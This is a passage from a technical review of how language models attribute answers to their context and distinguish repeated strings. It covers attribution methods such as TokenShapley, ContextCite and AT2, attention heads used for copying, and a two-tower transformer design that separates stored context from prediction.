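TokenShapley did less well in a later retest. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) measured how well several methods predict the effect of removing parts of the context. On HotpotQA, where answers draw on more than one passage, TokenShapley's predictions had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.12 with the actual effects, while ContextCite, which learns from random removals, reached 0.77 to 0.87. TokenShapley gives positive credit only to copies of words in the answer, so it would miss a passage that the model needed for reasoning but didn't quote.

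Trinh and colleagues caution that such tests favour methods that also work by removing text. When they tested whether Qwen3-8B could still answer multiple-choice questions, the three segments that TokenShapley ranked highest recovered 72 per cent of the benefit of the full context, compared with 67 per cent for ContextCite. A method can evidently be good at locating a quoted string but not at finding what an answer depends on, or the reverse.

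### Choosing heads instead of layers

Averaging over the many attention heads in a layer hides their differences. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the heads that a model needs to copy an answer from its context. They wrote passages containing a plausible but false answer, such as that the mountain Vinson Massif is in Africa, so a model could give this answer only by copying it. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on an unrelated passage, kept the other parts fixed, and measured the probability of the copied answer. Replacing about ten heads together made that probability very low.

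All the heads listed for Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 are in the second half of the network. This agrees with the view that copying happens late, but the measurement favours late heads because it counts only a head's direct effect on the output.

Some of these heads attend almost entirely to the answer's location in the passage. Basu and colleagues used one such head per model to attribute answers, such as one in the nineteenth of Vicuna's 32 layers. This method did better than prompting the model for its source or searching for the most similar sentence. In two examples, the answer appeared in several places ("Russia" in one example, "Gujarat" in the other), and the head picked out the sentence that supported it. Two chosen examples can't establish how reliable this is, but they show that a single head can pick out the relevant occurrence of a repeated string without any comparison of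 whole hidden states.

The method depends on the model copying from the passage. The attribution score (F1) was 0.14 when Basu and colleagues restricted the model to answering "yes" or "no", and 0.48 when the answer also had to include supporting words from the passage. Attention to the passage's answer also doesn't prove that the model copied it, because the head still attended there when a model ignored the passage and answered from memory. Strengthening the attention in three of the layers made the model use the passage's answer in 92 per cent of these cases.

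Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let the data decide which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each part $s$ of the context the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h}\theta_{lh}\,A_{lh}(s)$$

where $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ pays to $s$ while the model writes the answer. They fitted the weights $\theta_{lh}$ on 2,000 examples, removing random parts of each context 32 times and observing how the probability of the answer changed.

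In Phi-3.5-mini, the most useful heads were in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen trained for reasoning, they were spread across the network. Giving all heads the same weight worked poorly in Phi-3.5-mini, while the learned weights did about as well as methods that repeat the removals for each new answer. If a model's useful heads are spread over many layers, looking for a single best layer may be a poor way to describe how that model uses its context. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test repeated strings, so the weights may reflect relevance more than the ability to tell occurrences apart.

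### Separate weights for storing and predicting

The trade-off may also come from the model itself. Each hidden state must both store information for later tokens to read and predict the next token, and prediction can push the last layers to discard the current word. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) separates these two functions. A state tower processes the text and stores context, while a prediction tower with its own weights reads from it through attention and predicts the next token. The prediction tower passes nothing back to the state tower.

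Kim trained two designs from scratch and compared them with an ordinary transformer. In Two-tower, each prediction layer reads the state layer at its own depth, while in Sequential, every prediction layer reads the final state layer.

The two halves of the induction circuit mostly ended up in different towers. The state towers had the strongest previous-token heads, which put 71 to 89 per cent of their attention on the preceding token, compared with at most 39 per cent in the prediction towers. Heads in the prediction towers were better at attending to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Disabling the three strongest previous-token heads in the state tower harmed predictions of repeated word pairs about two to three times as much as predictions of tokens in general.

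Kim then trained linear probes to recover the previous token, with a lower loss meaning that the token is easier to recover. In the ordinary 12-layer transformer, the probe loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. In a Sequential model with 12 layers per tower, it was 2.03 at the top of the state tower and rose to 4.45 in the prediction tower. The sudden rise near the end of an ordinary transformer thus seems to come from the need to predict the next token. This fits the older finding that models trained to predict the next word discard more information about the current word than models trained for other tasks.

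Separation also improved the models. With 92 million parameters outside the vocabulary tables and the same computation per token, the ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.865, Two-tower 2.838 and Sequential 2.801. More than half of the total gain therefore came from reading the final state rather than from separate weights. Better copying explains little of the gain from Two-tower to Sequential, because tokens that complete an earlier word pair made up 19.3 per cent of the text but only 8 to 14 per cent of the improvement.

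Kim did not test exact matching against disambiguation. The probes tested for the previous token, not the current one, and no experiment required a model to choose between identical strings. Even in the state tower, one vector has to hold both the word and its context, so the conflict in the two-part model remains. When prediction layers could learn their own mixture of state layers, the final state layer had the largest weight, but later prediction layers still took about a third of their input from state layers 1 to 9 of 12. This would make sense if different depths provided different information, but it doesn't show what that information was.

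The full comparison covers models with up to 327 million parameters, which is small by current standards. A useful next step would be to run the span-matching test on the state tower. If exact matching no longer declined towards the top, that would mean prediction causes the decline in ordinary models. If it still declined, the cause would be mixing in context.

### What is left of the trade-off

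Layer 0 of a rotary model can't distinguish identical tokens under any measure that uses only their vectors. The advantage of deeper layers on repeated strings is also hard to explain as an artefact of the measurement, because none of the distortions obviously favours deeper layers. Averaging should have helped the early layers above layer 0 by increasing the share of context in their vectors, yet they still did worse than chance.

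The case for a trade-off is weaker on exact matching. Layer 0 is best at this because comparing its vectors is little more than comparing strings, which a program can do without a language model. Its lead over deeper layers also depends on the mix of spans and on comparing whole vectors. TokenShapley avoids the conflict by matching the string separately. These results don't rule out that a middle layer contains enough information about both the word and its context for an attention head to use either.

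The original curves could be recomputed with only exact matches of each repeated span as candidates, ranked by each layer's hidden states after subtracting that layer's average. Early layers' scores could then no longer fall because a passage without the string was chosen. If those scores rose to the level of the middle layers, failed string matching would have caused most of the original difference. Scores that stayed near chance would instead mean that telling the occurrences apart requires more depth.
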